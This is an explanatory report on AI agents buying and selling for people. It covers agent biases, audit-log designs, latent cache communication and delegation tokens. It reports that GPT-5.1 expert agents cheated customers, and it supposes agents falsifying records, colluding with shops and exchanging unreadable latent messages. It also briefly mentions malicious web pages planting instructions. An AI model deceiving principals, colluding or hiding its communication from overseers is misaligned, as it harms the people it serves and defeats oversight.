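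Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real goods for their owners. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then traded on Slack without consulting them. *Project Deal* ran the market four times and carried out the trades from one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

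People whose agents ran on Opus made about two more deals than people whose agents ran on Haiku, a weaker model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Items sold for $20.05 on average, so having the weaker agent cost a person roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

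People with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku, the weaker model. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't significantly improve its prices, so a person couldn't make up for a weak model with better instructions. The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues. Strangers with more at stake might watch their agents more closely, but they would still struggle to notice a loss without seeing what a better agent would have got.

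### Position on the page and the buyer's model

A seller's sales may also depend on details that neither she nor the customer thinks about. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and badges at random, and recorded what Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose. From this they estimated a score Uⱼ for each product, to which every attribute contributes, such that

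P(the agent picks j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. Being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score with Claude Sonnet 4. This makes the product e^1.224, or 3.4, times as likely to sell as an identical one directly below it. The equivalent figures are 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models disagreed about columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the leftmost, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two.

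Badges also had large effects. If an agent would otherwise pick a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised that rate to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. The effects persisted when the agent read a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so selling through a protocol would not remove them.

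Changes in a model's bias may hurt a small seller more than the bias itself. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from products in the bottom row to those in the top row, and sales shifted even though the products had not changed. A large retailer can test its listings against each new model, but a small seller would see only that her orders had stopped.

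Allouah and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of having a model rewrite a product's description to suit AI buyers. In three-quarters of cases this had no significant effect. In the rest it raised the product's share of sales, by up to 23.6 percentage points. A single seller therefore can't count on a rewrite to help, though trying one costs little.

Allouah and colleagues' experiment has no human baseline. People also favour the top of a page and respond to badges, so the experiment doesn't show that agents are more biased than the shoppers they replace. The position effect also doesn't appear everywhere. In Bansal and colleagues' market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their order in the search results. This may be because those agents could question the businesses before buying, whereas Allouah and colleagues' agents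 had to choose from one screen.

A marketplace could learn to profit from such biases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates one platform, six sellers and a shopping agent. The platform could rank products by quality or by what sellers paid, and the sellers could tailor their descriptions to the agent. When both sides learned by trial and error what earned them most, consumers' gains fell by 37%. When only the sellers adapted and the platform kept ranking by quality, consumers' gains rose by about 10%, because the better sellers could spend more on their descriptions. The shopping agent was a formula with biases taken from earlier studies, including Allouah and colleagues'. The percentages depend on those inputs, so they are less useful than the finding that the platform's ranking rule determined whether the sellers' tactics did harm.

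### When people gain and agents lose

People often treat machines worse than they treat one another, which researchers call the machine penalty. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment that used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. The experimenters sometimes lied to players about whether their partner was a person or a bot. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the experimenters told those partners they were playing a bot.

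Being taken for an AI can cost people money. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 Americans bargained online in groups of three. Any two players could agree how to split 12 points and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled "Human".

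Exclusion explained only 29% of that gap. The rest came from worse terms in the deals that AI-labelled players joined. Human-labelled players facing one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The gap was almost the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so someone who sends an agent to bargain with people may get a worse deal. Since every player was human, the experiment measures reactions to the label. A real agent might bargain better or worse than these players did.

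The machine penalty gives people some protection as long as people decide whom to deal with. If the woman in Ohio compares two sellers herself, she may well favour the human one, but when her agent compares them, her preference has no effect unless she thought to tell the agent about it.

Agents can also benefit consumers. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, the leading commercial models left customers better off than always buying from the cheapest place with the right menu, because the agents could ask about features that the menu didn't show. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied a harder market, in which the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as with car repairs. They had four GPT-5.1 agents act as sellers and four as customers, and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people.

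Most of these markets broke down when the agents met only once, unless the experts were liable for solving the problem or were told to maximise everyone's welfare. Over 16 rounds, far more customers took part than in the human experiment, and prices were lower. Gains moved from experts to customers, most of all when the experts were told to care about others. But experts without such instructions kept cheating, and a few experts took a much larger share of the trade than in the human markets.

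The customers' agents were easy to cheat because they looked at prices and ignored the experts' incentives. In the experiment, a minor repair costs the expert 2 and a major one costs 6. Suppose an expert charges 5 for the minor repair and 7 for the major one. The prices look low, but the expert earns 3 on a minor repair and only 1 on a major one, so it has a reason to do the minor repair on a car that needs the major one. A customer who worked this out would go to an expert who charged 3 and 7 and earned 1 on either repair.

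Lower prices help people as shoppers but hurt them as sellers. A mechanic competing with these agents would find plenty of customers but make very little profit serving them.

### Older and newer models

Several of these results come from models that are now old, and none of the experiments used a model released in 2026.

| Finding | Models tested | Do newer models repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents favour the first offer (Bansal and colleagues) | Mostly 2025 models, and GPT-4o from 2024 | Yes, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
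| Agents prefer machine-written text (Laurito and colleagues) | All from before 2025 | Unknown |
| Agents discount human advice (Feng and colleagues) | ChatGPT-4 | Unknown |
| Stronger agents get better deals (Zhu and colleagues) | From GPT-3.5 to o3 | Yes, Claude Opus 4.5 against Haiku 4.5 |
| Position on the page affects sales (Allouah and colleagues) | Mainly three 2025 models | Yes, but the favoured position changes |

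Newer models make fewer simple mistakes. When Allouah and colleagues made one of eight identical products 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the bargain more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o missed it 25% of the time, while GPT-4.1 missed small discounts about 9% of the time. In Bansal and colleagues' market, fake awards and invented reviews drew extra payments from GPT-4o but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the worst at waiting for a second offer, so more capable models can evidently still behave in ways that hurt slower sellers.

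A stronger agent's advantage is likely to last as long as some people have better agents than others, because it depends on the difference between two models rather than on a flaw in either.

### Why an agent might prefer to deal with an agent

There are three explanations for why agents might deal more readily with one another than with people. They may be biased, it may cost them less to deal with software, or they may be better able to predict what another agent will do. A simple formula separates them. Suppose an agent scores each possible seller as

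score = q × G − (1 − q) × L − c + b

Here q is the agent's estimate of the chance that the deal will go as agreed, G is what its principal gains if it does, L is what she loses if it doesn't, and c is the cost of waiting and exchanging messages. The last term, b, is bias, a preference that doesn't benefit the principal.

If an order of bowls costs $40 and is worth $60 to the customer, G is $20 and L is $40. The customer's agent puts the chance of success at 99% for a shop run by software and 95% for the potter, whose record it can't check. Dealing with the shop costs one cent, and waiting for the potter's replies costs 50 cents. Even with no bias, the shop scores $19.39 and the potter $16.50. The potter would have to charge $2.89 less to match the shop, $2.40 of it because the agent is less sure of her and 49 cents because she is slower to deal with.

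The evidence for bias comes mainly from Laurito and colleagues. The models they tested chose between two descriptions of the same product, with no waiting and no seller to assess, so neither delay nor predictions about the seller easily explain the result. Feng and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 each source's recent errors, and it still gave slightly less weight to sources labelled human. That could reflect bias or a prediction that people would be less consistent in future. The preference for first offers is also a bias, but it favours speed rather than machines, so it would disadvantage an agent that replied late as much as a person who did.

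Bansal and colleagues emphasise lower cost as the explanation. A business may not list every option on its website, so a person has to telephone to ask, whereas two agents can go through all the combinations for almost nothing. Customers share in this saving.

Better prediction is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. A software seller might be easier to predict because it always answers in the same format and holds its price for a stated time. But Affonso points out that a predictable agent is also easy to exploit, which harms its principal. Human shoppers vary, so a trick that works on some of them fails on others, whereas millions of customers who use the same model share its weaknesses.

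The explanations call for different remedies. If the potter is as reliable as the shop, a delivery record that agents can check would recover her $2.40. With a batch auction, she would no longer lose the sale by replying slowly, but customers would have to wait for their orders to be confirmed. Removing bias involves no such trade-off, because an agent that favours a seller for its prose style or its place on the page is also failing its principal.

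## Keeping records that people can read

A delivery record that agents can check would help the potter win orders, but she also needs a record she can read herself if an order goes wrong. Suppose a customer's agent buys six bowls for $40 and the customer complains that she wanted eight. To settle the dispute, someone has to find out which agent placed the order, on whose authority, what each side offered, what they agreed to, and whether a person approved the deal. A readable record is a log or document in which a person can find these facts.

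Ordinary logs rarely contain all of this. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that a log may show that a payment went through without linking it to what the user wanted or approved.

### Messages and task states in Agent2Agent

The messages between the two agents are the obvious place to look. Many agents exchange these through Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the protocol's developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026 and that the project moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

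Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes its skills. Another agent sends it a message, which can contain text, structured data, a web link or a file's raw bytes. The receiving agent may reply directly or open a task, and it returns a task's results as "artifacts", such as an order confirmation. Neither agent sees the other's tools, memory or plans.

If the customer's agent orders bowls from the pottery's agent, the task starts as "submitted" and becomes "working". If the pottery's agent needs to know which glaze the customer wants, it changes the task to "input required" and asks. The customer's agent replies under the same task number, and work resumes. If credentials are missing, the task becomes "authentication required" instead. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, after which it accepts no more messages. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference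 for developers, lists these eight states and a ninth for tasks whose state is unknown.

A2A has a built-in way to wait for a person, but it doesn't ensure that a person answers. AG2's *Advanced*, a guide to one framework for building agents, explains that the question goes to a function in the client's software. In the guide's example, this function asks someone at a keyboard, but a developer could write one that answers automatically. The question also doesn't appear in the final response, so someone who reads only the response wouldn't know about the pause.

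A2A labels every message from the requesting side as coming from the "user", even if another agent wrote it. A "user" message that reads "yes, go ahead" therefore doesn't prove that a person agreed.

The history may also have gaps. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agent doing the task decides which messages to keep, and it need not keep those sent before the task began. If two agents haggled over a price and opened a task only once they had agreed, the history might not include the haggling. Clients may rely on the history for important information only if the two sides have arranged this separately. In a dispute, the customer would depend on a history that the pottery's agent had selected. Her own agent should keep a copy of the messages, and the two agents should put the final terms in an artifact.

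### Linking log entries with hashes

A separate log can record more than the messages do. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identifier, the type of action and the outcome. It is an internet draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts expire after six months unless updated.

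To expose later changes, each record contains a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash. For record N, the rule is

previous hash(N) = SHA-256(record N − 1)

where SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. If someone alters the time in record 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 6. Correcting record 6 changes its own hash, so record 7 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

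Linking each record to the previous one by a hash stops someone who can alter only one record. A person who controls the whole log can quickly recompute every later hash, and deleting the last few records breaks no links. The links are therefore much more useful if someone else holds a copy of the latest hash. Sharif recommends storing a final hash for each session in a separate system, and also allows for signatures and timestamps from an outside authority.

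When an agent writes a record matters as well as what the record contains. Sharif's first version, from March 2026, required no record before an action. An agent could have paid first, checked its permission afterwards or not at all, and still produced a valid log. Since August, the draft has required agents to record refusals and referrals to a person before anything happens. Systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must also write a record before every payment. A shopping agent probably isn't in that class, so the payment rule would not cover the bowls.

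### A log entry and a plain account of the same deal

Here is a shortened, invented entry in Sharif's format, written just before the customer's agent pays:

```
timestamp:     2026-11-12T15:04:07Z
agent_id:      urn:agent:buyer-71.example
action_type:   tool_call
action_detail: tool_name: checkout
               parameters_hash: 9c1e...4b07
record_phase:  pre_execution
outcome:       success
prev_hash:     e07a...d215
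```

The customer and the potter would need something more like this:

> At 10:04 a.m. on 12 November, Ruth Adams's shopping agent ordered six blue bowls from Hill Street Pottery for $40, with delivery by 20 November. Ms Adams had allowed it to spend up to $50. The agent first offered $34, and the pottery asked for $42. Ms Adams approved the $40 order at 10:03. The payment went through at 10:05.

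Of the details in the account, the entry contains little more than the time and an identifier for the agent. Even "success" is misleading, because in a record written before an action it means that the agent had permission to go ahead, not that the payment went through. None of the 12 mandatory fields names the principal. An optional field records who overrode the agent, but Sharif recommends filling it with a role or pseudonym.

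The draft keeps the terms of the deal out of the log to protect privacy. Agents may store only hashes of what they sent and received, and a firm that wants to keep the originals has to store them in a separate system. Ms Adams can hash her own copy of the order and check that it matches, but without a copy she can't work out from the hash how many bowls her agent ordered.

Hashes don't fully protect privacy either. If an outsider knows everything in a customer's order except a price below $1,000, there are only 100,000 possibilities, to the cent. A laptop can hash them all in less than a second, and the one that matches the recorded hash reveals the price. The outsider could do this even though the hash may be useless to the customer.

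A better arrangement would keep the terms as structured data that both sides can see, and use a fixed template to turn them into sentences. A language model could write a smoother account, but it might get the number of bowls wrong. Storing accounts of a million deals, at 500 bytes each, would take only 500 megabytes.

### Records that the agent cannot write

An agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. Sharif permits self-logging for agents with weak proof of identity. For other agents, Sharif recommends that a separate program write the records, such as a gateway through which all their traffic passes. A log's usefulness also depends on how reliably its agent IDs can be traced to someone who can answer for them.

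Kuehlewind and Birkholz, who work at Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, divide the work among the parties. The user's software records what the user asked for and approved, the agent records what it did, and the shop records the request that actually reached it. A shared reference number connects the records. Their draft defines four types:

- Interaction records contain instructions, approvals and refusals.
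- Action records contain what happened at the point where an action took effect.
- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records show when permission began, changed or ended.

Together these records come close to the account that Ms Adams needs. If her instruction was for eight bowls and her agent's record showed six, an auditor could see where the error arose. Separate records also make lying harder, because if an agent falsified its record, it would not match the shop's. But they would not expose a lie that the agent and the shop had agreed on.

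The draft offers two further kinds of evidence about a record, though neither proves that the record's contents are true. Attestation shows what software produced the record and what state that software was in at the time. A transparency log shows that the record existed at a certain time, because the log is a public or shared list that an operator can add to but cannot quietly delete from.

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes such a log in more detail. The platform that issues an agent's identity signs every entry, so the agent can't write or alter entries. The log arranges its hashes in a tree, which lets someone check that an entry is in the log without downloading the rest. The check needs about log₂(n) hashes for n entries, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

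However, the log doesn't have to contain any deals. It only has to record when an agent's identity is issued or revoked, and when the agent is suspended, reinstated or deprecated. Ms Adams could learn that her agent was in good standing on 12 November, but not what it bought. She would also have to trust the platform, which might fail to log an event or show different versions of the log to different people. Outside witnesses and monitors could catch the platform showing different versions, but Hood leaves the rules for them to a later draft.

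### Recording what people decide

People who review an agent's work often change it, and the reason may be found only in a chat or in the reviewer's memory. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), from the company Brightbeam AI, proposes a shared workspace that records such decisions. A program called the coordinator checks each message and adds it to a log that nobody is supposed to edit.

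In one CHAP example, an agent drafts a reply to a customer whose order arrived broken. A reviewer, Alice, rewrites a sentence and adds a goodwill credit. The log keeps a hash of the draft, each of her edits, the final reply and her reason, that the tone was too procedural for a customer of eight years. An optional flag shows whether she reworded the agent's decision or replaced it with a different one. CHAP also records whether a person declined to decide or didn't reply, while many logs would show both as a delay.

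Of the designs here, CHAP gives the best account of human judgment. It is still a draft, although working versions exist in two programming languages. A minimal setup relies on an honest coordinator, and signatures and outside logs are optional. Shahid and colleagues don't promise that the records will satisfy any regulator. The agent, the coordinator and Alice are the members of their example workspace. The customer is only the subject of their work, so she would need a separate right to see why she was given or refused the credit.

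| Design | Who writes or selects the record? | Does it contain the terms? | Does it show who approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A task history | The agent doing the task | Yes, if the agent keeps them | Not reliably |
| Sharif's audit trail | The agent or a separate program | Only as hashes | Sometimes, under a role or pseudonym |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture | User, agent and shop, each for its own part | It can | Yes |
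| Hood's log | The platform that issued the agent's identity | Not required | No |
| CHAP | The coordinator | Yes, directly or through links | Yes, with reasons for changes |

No single design gives Ms Adams everything, but the designs could work together. A2A could carry the terms, a gateway could write the log, and an outside operator could hold the latest hash. Signed purchase mandates could prove her permission.

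### Passing a model's internal state instead of text

All of these designs are easier to use when the agents' messages are in words. In latent communication, agents pass each other internal model states instead of text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value", both lists of numbers. Roughly, the key helps determine when the token is relevant, and the value holds the information the model then uses. The model stores both in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

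Normally, when one agent reads a long contract for another, it builds a cache, writes a summary one token at a time and sends the text. The second agent then processes the summary to build its own cache. With latent communication, the first agent sends its cache instead, or a translated and compressed version of it. The second agent combines this with its own cache and can answer questions about the contract without reading any of its text.

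When agents pass their internal states directly instead of writing summaries, they save the time spent writing and rereading them. This may also preserve detail. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 works on latent communication, notes that one token carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind it takes tens of thousands of bits to store. That state can include alternatives and doubts that the chosen word leaves out. But a longer message carries more information than a single token, and the receiver may not need much of the internal state.

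In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) measured the gains on 5,899 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They gave one copy of a small model (0.6 billion parameters) five paragraphs, one of which contained one of the facts. They gave a second copy five different paragraphs, one of which contained the other fact, and had it answer with the first copy's help.

| What the answering model received | Time to first token | Time to full answer | Exactly correct |
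|---|---|---|---|
| Its own five paragraphs and a text message of up to 50 tokens | 250 ms | 342 ms | 18.8% |
| Its own five paragraphs and a text message of up to 200 tokens | 410 ms | 502 ms | 20.5% |
| Its own five paragraphs and a compressed cache | 48 ms | 94 ms | 25.3% |
| All ten paragraphs, no message | 18 ms | 117 ms | 16.8% |

The headline figure of 8.5 times faster measures the wait for the first token, which is 48 milliseconds against 410 milliseconds for the longest text messages. For the full answer, the speedup is 5.3 times, or 3.6 times compared with the shortest messages.

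The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret. Rossi and colleagues used questions from the same collection to train the program that translates the cache, but gave the text-only models no such training. The trained system even beat a model that could read all ten paragraphs itself, so part of its advantage probably came from learning how to answer this kind of question rather than from a better message. The speed gain is separate, because it comes from skipping the written message.

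### Present limits of latent communication

A developer needs access to the internal states of both models to use this method. Companies that sell access to a model usually supply its text but not its cache. The states must also be compatible, and 12 of the 18 works in Liu's survey assume that both agents run the same model. Translating states between different models is possible, but it generally takes training and may fail on models or tasks the training did not cover.

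An uncompressed cache is also large. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where "heads" are parallel units within each layer, and the 2 covers keys and values. For an illustrative model with 32 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, a cache of 1,000 tokens takes up 131 megabytes. The same passage as text takes up about 4 kilobytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the cache needs about a second to arrive, which is more than the 0.4 seconds that Rossi and colleagues saved.

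This obstacle may not last, because the method compresses the sender's whole cache into the space of a single token. In the illustrative model, that would be 131 kilobytes, which the same connection could carry in about a millisecond. Training took only about 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

Latent messages are also a security risk. Liu cites evidence that checks on the visible text can miss tampering with a cache, and warns that data from another session could contaminate later answers without leaving a readable trace. A signature can show that nobody altered a cache in transit, but not that the sender's message was harmless.

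For now, these limits make latent communication much more practical within one company than between two. But one company could run the agents for a large part of a market. If the same provider ran Ms Adams's agent and the pottery's on the same model, it would have access to both caches and wouldn't need to translate between them. A provider as popular as Meta would have many chances to do this.

A2A messages may carry raw bytes, so two agents could follow the protocol and still exchange a cache, leaving a complete log that nobody could read.

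### Translation, text at boundaries, or outcomes only

One option is to let agents communicate however they like and translate their messages when someone asks. This would preserve the full gain in speed. But a second model would probably have to do the translation, and a fluent translation can be wrong. People could partly test a translation by giving it to another copy of the receiving agent and checking whether it makes the same decision. A different decision might mean the translation missed something, but the translation could still leave out a detail without changing that decision.

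Translation also requires the operator to keep every cache and the exact model that produced it. With ten messages per deal, a million deals would take up about 1.3 terabytes in the compressed form above, which is manageable, but a thousand times as much uncompressed.

The second option is to allow latent messages inside a firm but require text for messages that enter or leave it. Liu likewise prefers text when agents from different organisations communicate or people need to review the exchange. For most shopping, the delay would be trivial. If text adds 0.4 seconds per message, a ten-message negotiation takes four seconds longer, which Ms Adams would hardly notice. A firm whose agents exchange millions of messages a day would notice, but most of those messages would be internal and therefore exempt.

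Requiring text whenever two agents have different principals would be better than a rule about firms, which would miss the case where one provider runs both agents. Under this requirement, Ms Adams's agent could use latent messages with its own helpers, but not with the pottery's agent.

Where speed matters more, Liu suggests sending a short readable statement with the latent message. A cryptographic link can prove that the two belong together, but not that they mean the same thing. The law could help by treating only the readable terms as binding. If an agent agreed to eight bowls in its cache but six in its text, it would have bought six, so both sides would have a strong reason to put the important terms in the text.

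The remaining option is to log only outcomes, such as the goods, the price and the delivery date. This is cheap and private, and would be enough to settle most complaints about late or missing goods. But it leaves out refused offers. If buying agents regularly ignored the potter because she replied third, the log would not show it, because there would be no deal to record. The log also would not show that a seller had won an order with a false claim about a rival.

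For ordinary trade, the most sensible combination is for agents with different principals to communicate in text, with a record of the offers and the outcome. Translation on demand is better suited to investigating what went wrong inside a firm.

### Whether a record is true, and whether anyone reads it

A record can be false from the start; for example, if Ms Adams's agent orders six bowls but writes "eight bowls", hash links will preserve the mistake. A recorded explanation can be false too. Sharif's format has an optional hash of the agent's reasoning, which could later confirm what explanation the agent recorded, but not whether that was the real cause of its decision.

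Checking a record for faithfulness requires evidence from elsewhere, such as the shop's copy, the bank statement or the parcel itself. An auditor doesn't have to check every deal. If a share f of records is false and she checks n at random, the chance that she finds at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one record in a hundred is false, someone who checks 300 records at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the log covers ten thousand deals or ten million. This assumes they can recognise a false record, and they may not if an agent and a shop have agreed to give the same false account.

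An accurate record is of little use if nobody can access it or nobody reads it. Access depends partly on how long the record is kept and who holds it. Sharif recommends keeping records for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, so the log of a purchase could be deleted before the buyer discovers a fault in the goods. The potter may need the buying agent's log to show that it misquoted her, but none of these drafts by itself gives her a legal right to see it.

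Few people will read a log of every purchase, but it can still deter cheating as long as cheats expect someone to check it after a complaint or during an audit. A plain-language account matters most then, because the person who complains is unlikely to be an engineer.

Some harms can be seen only by comparing many records. A perfect transcript of one sale in Anthropic's office market would not have shown the disadvantage of having a weaker agent. A marketplace could compare its deals and publish average prices by type of agent, or the share of orders that went to sellers who replied within a second. The potter could then find out whether she was losing orders because of her bowls or her reply times, without seeing anyone else's private messages.

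## Tying each agent to someone who answers for it

The log of Ms Adams's order lists the buying agent only as "buyer-71". If something goes wrong with the order, the potter has to find out who is responsible for the agent and whether they agreed to the purchase. She can't sue a program, so she needs a link from the agent to a legally recognized person or company.

An agent's own claim about who is behind it is not enough. The agents that posted on the German message board said OpenAI made them, but anyone could have typed that.

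### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into three parts. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person. Certification backs up claims about how the agent works. An agent ID labels one particular agent and can carry the results of its identity binding and certification.

Identity binding means authenticating a person or company, for instance by checking a passport or an existing account, and then linking that identity to the agent. The identity doesn't have to be public. Chan and colleagues compare the arrangement to number plates, which can be traced to a driver only through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release one for good reason, as internet providers sometimes do in criminal investigations. Alternatively, an agent might prove that a real person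 is responsible for it without revealing who.

If agents aren't bound to legal identities, one person can use them to pretend to be many people. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. If each account had been tied to a legal identity, he would have needed many accomplices or stolen identities.

Binding an agent to someone's identity also creates risks, because whoever holds the names can leak them, and the loss of anonymity could deter whistleblowers or expose people to harassment. Chan and colleagues therefore think binding is unsuitable for some uses of agents. They also doubt that anyone could link every mouse click to an identity, and suggest that linking groups of actions may be better. For the potter, one link per order would be enough.

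Certification covers an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without asking a person, and whether it deletes sensitive information afterwards. Verifying these claims is the hard part. An auditor can check which tools an agent has, but nobody can yet guarantee that it will never break a rule.

Certifiers can also be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checks. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. This can happen when dishonest applicants are more likely to seek certification. Suppose one agent in ten is dishonest, and an auditor passes half of the dishonest agents and 95% of the honest ones. If every agent applies, 5.5% of the certified agents are dishonest. If all the dishonest agents apply but only a fifth of the honest ones do,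 the figure is 23%, more than twice the rate among all agents. A seal is therefore more reliable when nearly every agent has to apply for it.

An agent ID identifies a single running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools. When millions of people use Muse, a shop that knows only that Muse placed an order can't tell which copy placed it. With an ID, the shop can block one misbehaving copy without blocking the others. If an agent splits a harmful job among several helpers, their IDs can lead back to the agent that created them. Internet addresses are a poor substitute because they change and several users may share one.

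IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them and can require them. A channel built for agents can require an ID from every user, but a shop whose web pages serve both people and agents can't, since its human customers have no such ID. An ID can also help attackers learn which sites a rich person's agent often visits, so that they can plant instructions there to trick it.

### Proving that an agent acts for someone

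Ms Adams could give her agent her password. The agent would then log in as her, and the pottery's records would show only Ruth Adams. This is impersonation, and in a dispute nobody could tell from the login whether she or the agent had placed the order. With on-behalf-of access, the agent uses its own credentials and presents proof of her permission, so the records show buyer-71 acting for Ruth Adams. The pottery could then block the agent without locking her out of her account.

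South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose building such proof from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These protocols are behind many "sign in with" buttons and the screens where users let an app read their calendar. The proposal uses three tokens, which are digitally signed pieces of data. An ID token describes the user, an agent-ID token describes the agent, and a new delegation token connects them.

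To issue the delegation token, Ms Adams first signs in to her identity provider, the company that vouches for who she is. She registers her agent there, although the agent's maker could do this for her in the background. She then signs a delegation token, which in readable form might look like this invented one:

```
agent:        buyer-71 (hash of its agent-ID token: 5d0c...e1f9)
acting for:   Ruth Adams (hash of her ID token: a83b...77c2)
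may:          see past orders, place orders
may not:      change the address or password
valid:        12 November 2026, 10:00 to 11:00
revocation:   ask Ms Adams's identity provider
signed by:    Ruth Adams
```

When the agent presents the token, the pottery's software checks the signature and confirms that the two hashes match genuine ID tokens. It then checks that the time falls within the hour, that placing an order is on the list, and that Ms Adams hasn't revoked the token. A careful shop would also ask the agent to sign a random number with its own private key, because otherwise anyone who copied the token could use it.

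Expiry and revocation also limit the damage if someone steals the key as well as the token. Suppose a thief gets both at 10:10. If nobody notices, he can place orders until the token expires at 11:00. If Ms Adams notices at 10:30 and revokes the token, and the pottery checks for revocations every five minutes, he can place orders until 10:35 at the latest. If the token were valid for 30 days, he could keep ordering for about a month unless she revoked it. Neither expiry nor revocation cancels the orders he has already placed.

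Very short tokens are safer but need frequent renewal. A job that lasts eight hours needs 96 tokens of five minutes each. If Ms Adams had to approve every one, she would soon stop reading the requests, a problem that South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". If software renewed the tokens automatically, the agent might keep its access long after she had forgotten about it.

The limits in a token work best as fixed rules about which data and functions the agent can reach. South and colleagues think plain-language instructions are not enough on their own, because people may disagree about what counts as a "private email", and text on a malicious web page might lead the agent to ignore its instructions. They suggest having a language model turn the user's request into fixed rules for her to review. A malicious page could still lead buyer-71 to try to change Ms Adams's address, but the pottery's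 ordinary software would block the change.

A valid token doesn't show whether the agent did what Ms Adams wanted within those limits. If she asked for eight bowls and buyer-71 ordered six, every check would succeed.

### When one agent hires another

Suppose the pottery doesn't deliver, so buyer-71 hires an agent from a courier-comparison service, and that agent hires a third to book a van. The van company needs to know that the job started with Ms Adams and that nobody along the way added powers she never gave. For each agent n in the chain, two rules should hold:

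permissions(n) ⊆ permissions(n − 1)

expiry(n) ≤ expiry(n − 1)

An agent can therefore pass on some or all of its permissions, but only for as long as it holds them. The booking agent might get the pickup address and an hour to arrange the van, but no access to Ms Adams's past orders.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, has a format for such chains. The token lists the person as its subject and the current agent as its actor, with earlier agents nested inside. But a service that follows the standard bases its decision on the person and the current actor, and treats the earlier agents as information only. If the van company had banned the courier-comparison agent for fraud, it could still accept a booking that this agent had arranged through another agent.

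Revocation is also harder in a chain. If Ms Adams cancels buyer-71's token, the van company will notice only if it checks every link back to her. The links may belong to different companies with different identity providers, and each handover can lose information. If one handover in fifty fails to record who gave the authority, a chain of five handovers is complete only about 90% of the time.

The hired agents also answer to someone other than Ms Adams. The courier-comparison service runs its agent for profit and chose how it works, much as a removal firm chooses its own drivers. A useful record would name the service along with the agent and the customer. If the record showed only that everyone was acting for Ms Adams, she might be blamed for mistakes by companies she had never heard of.

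### Central providers and credentials that people hold

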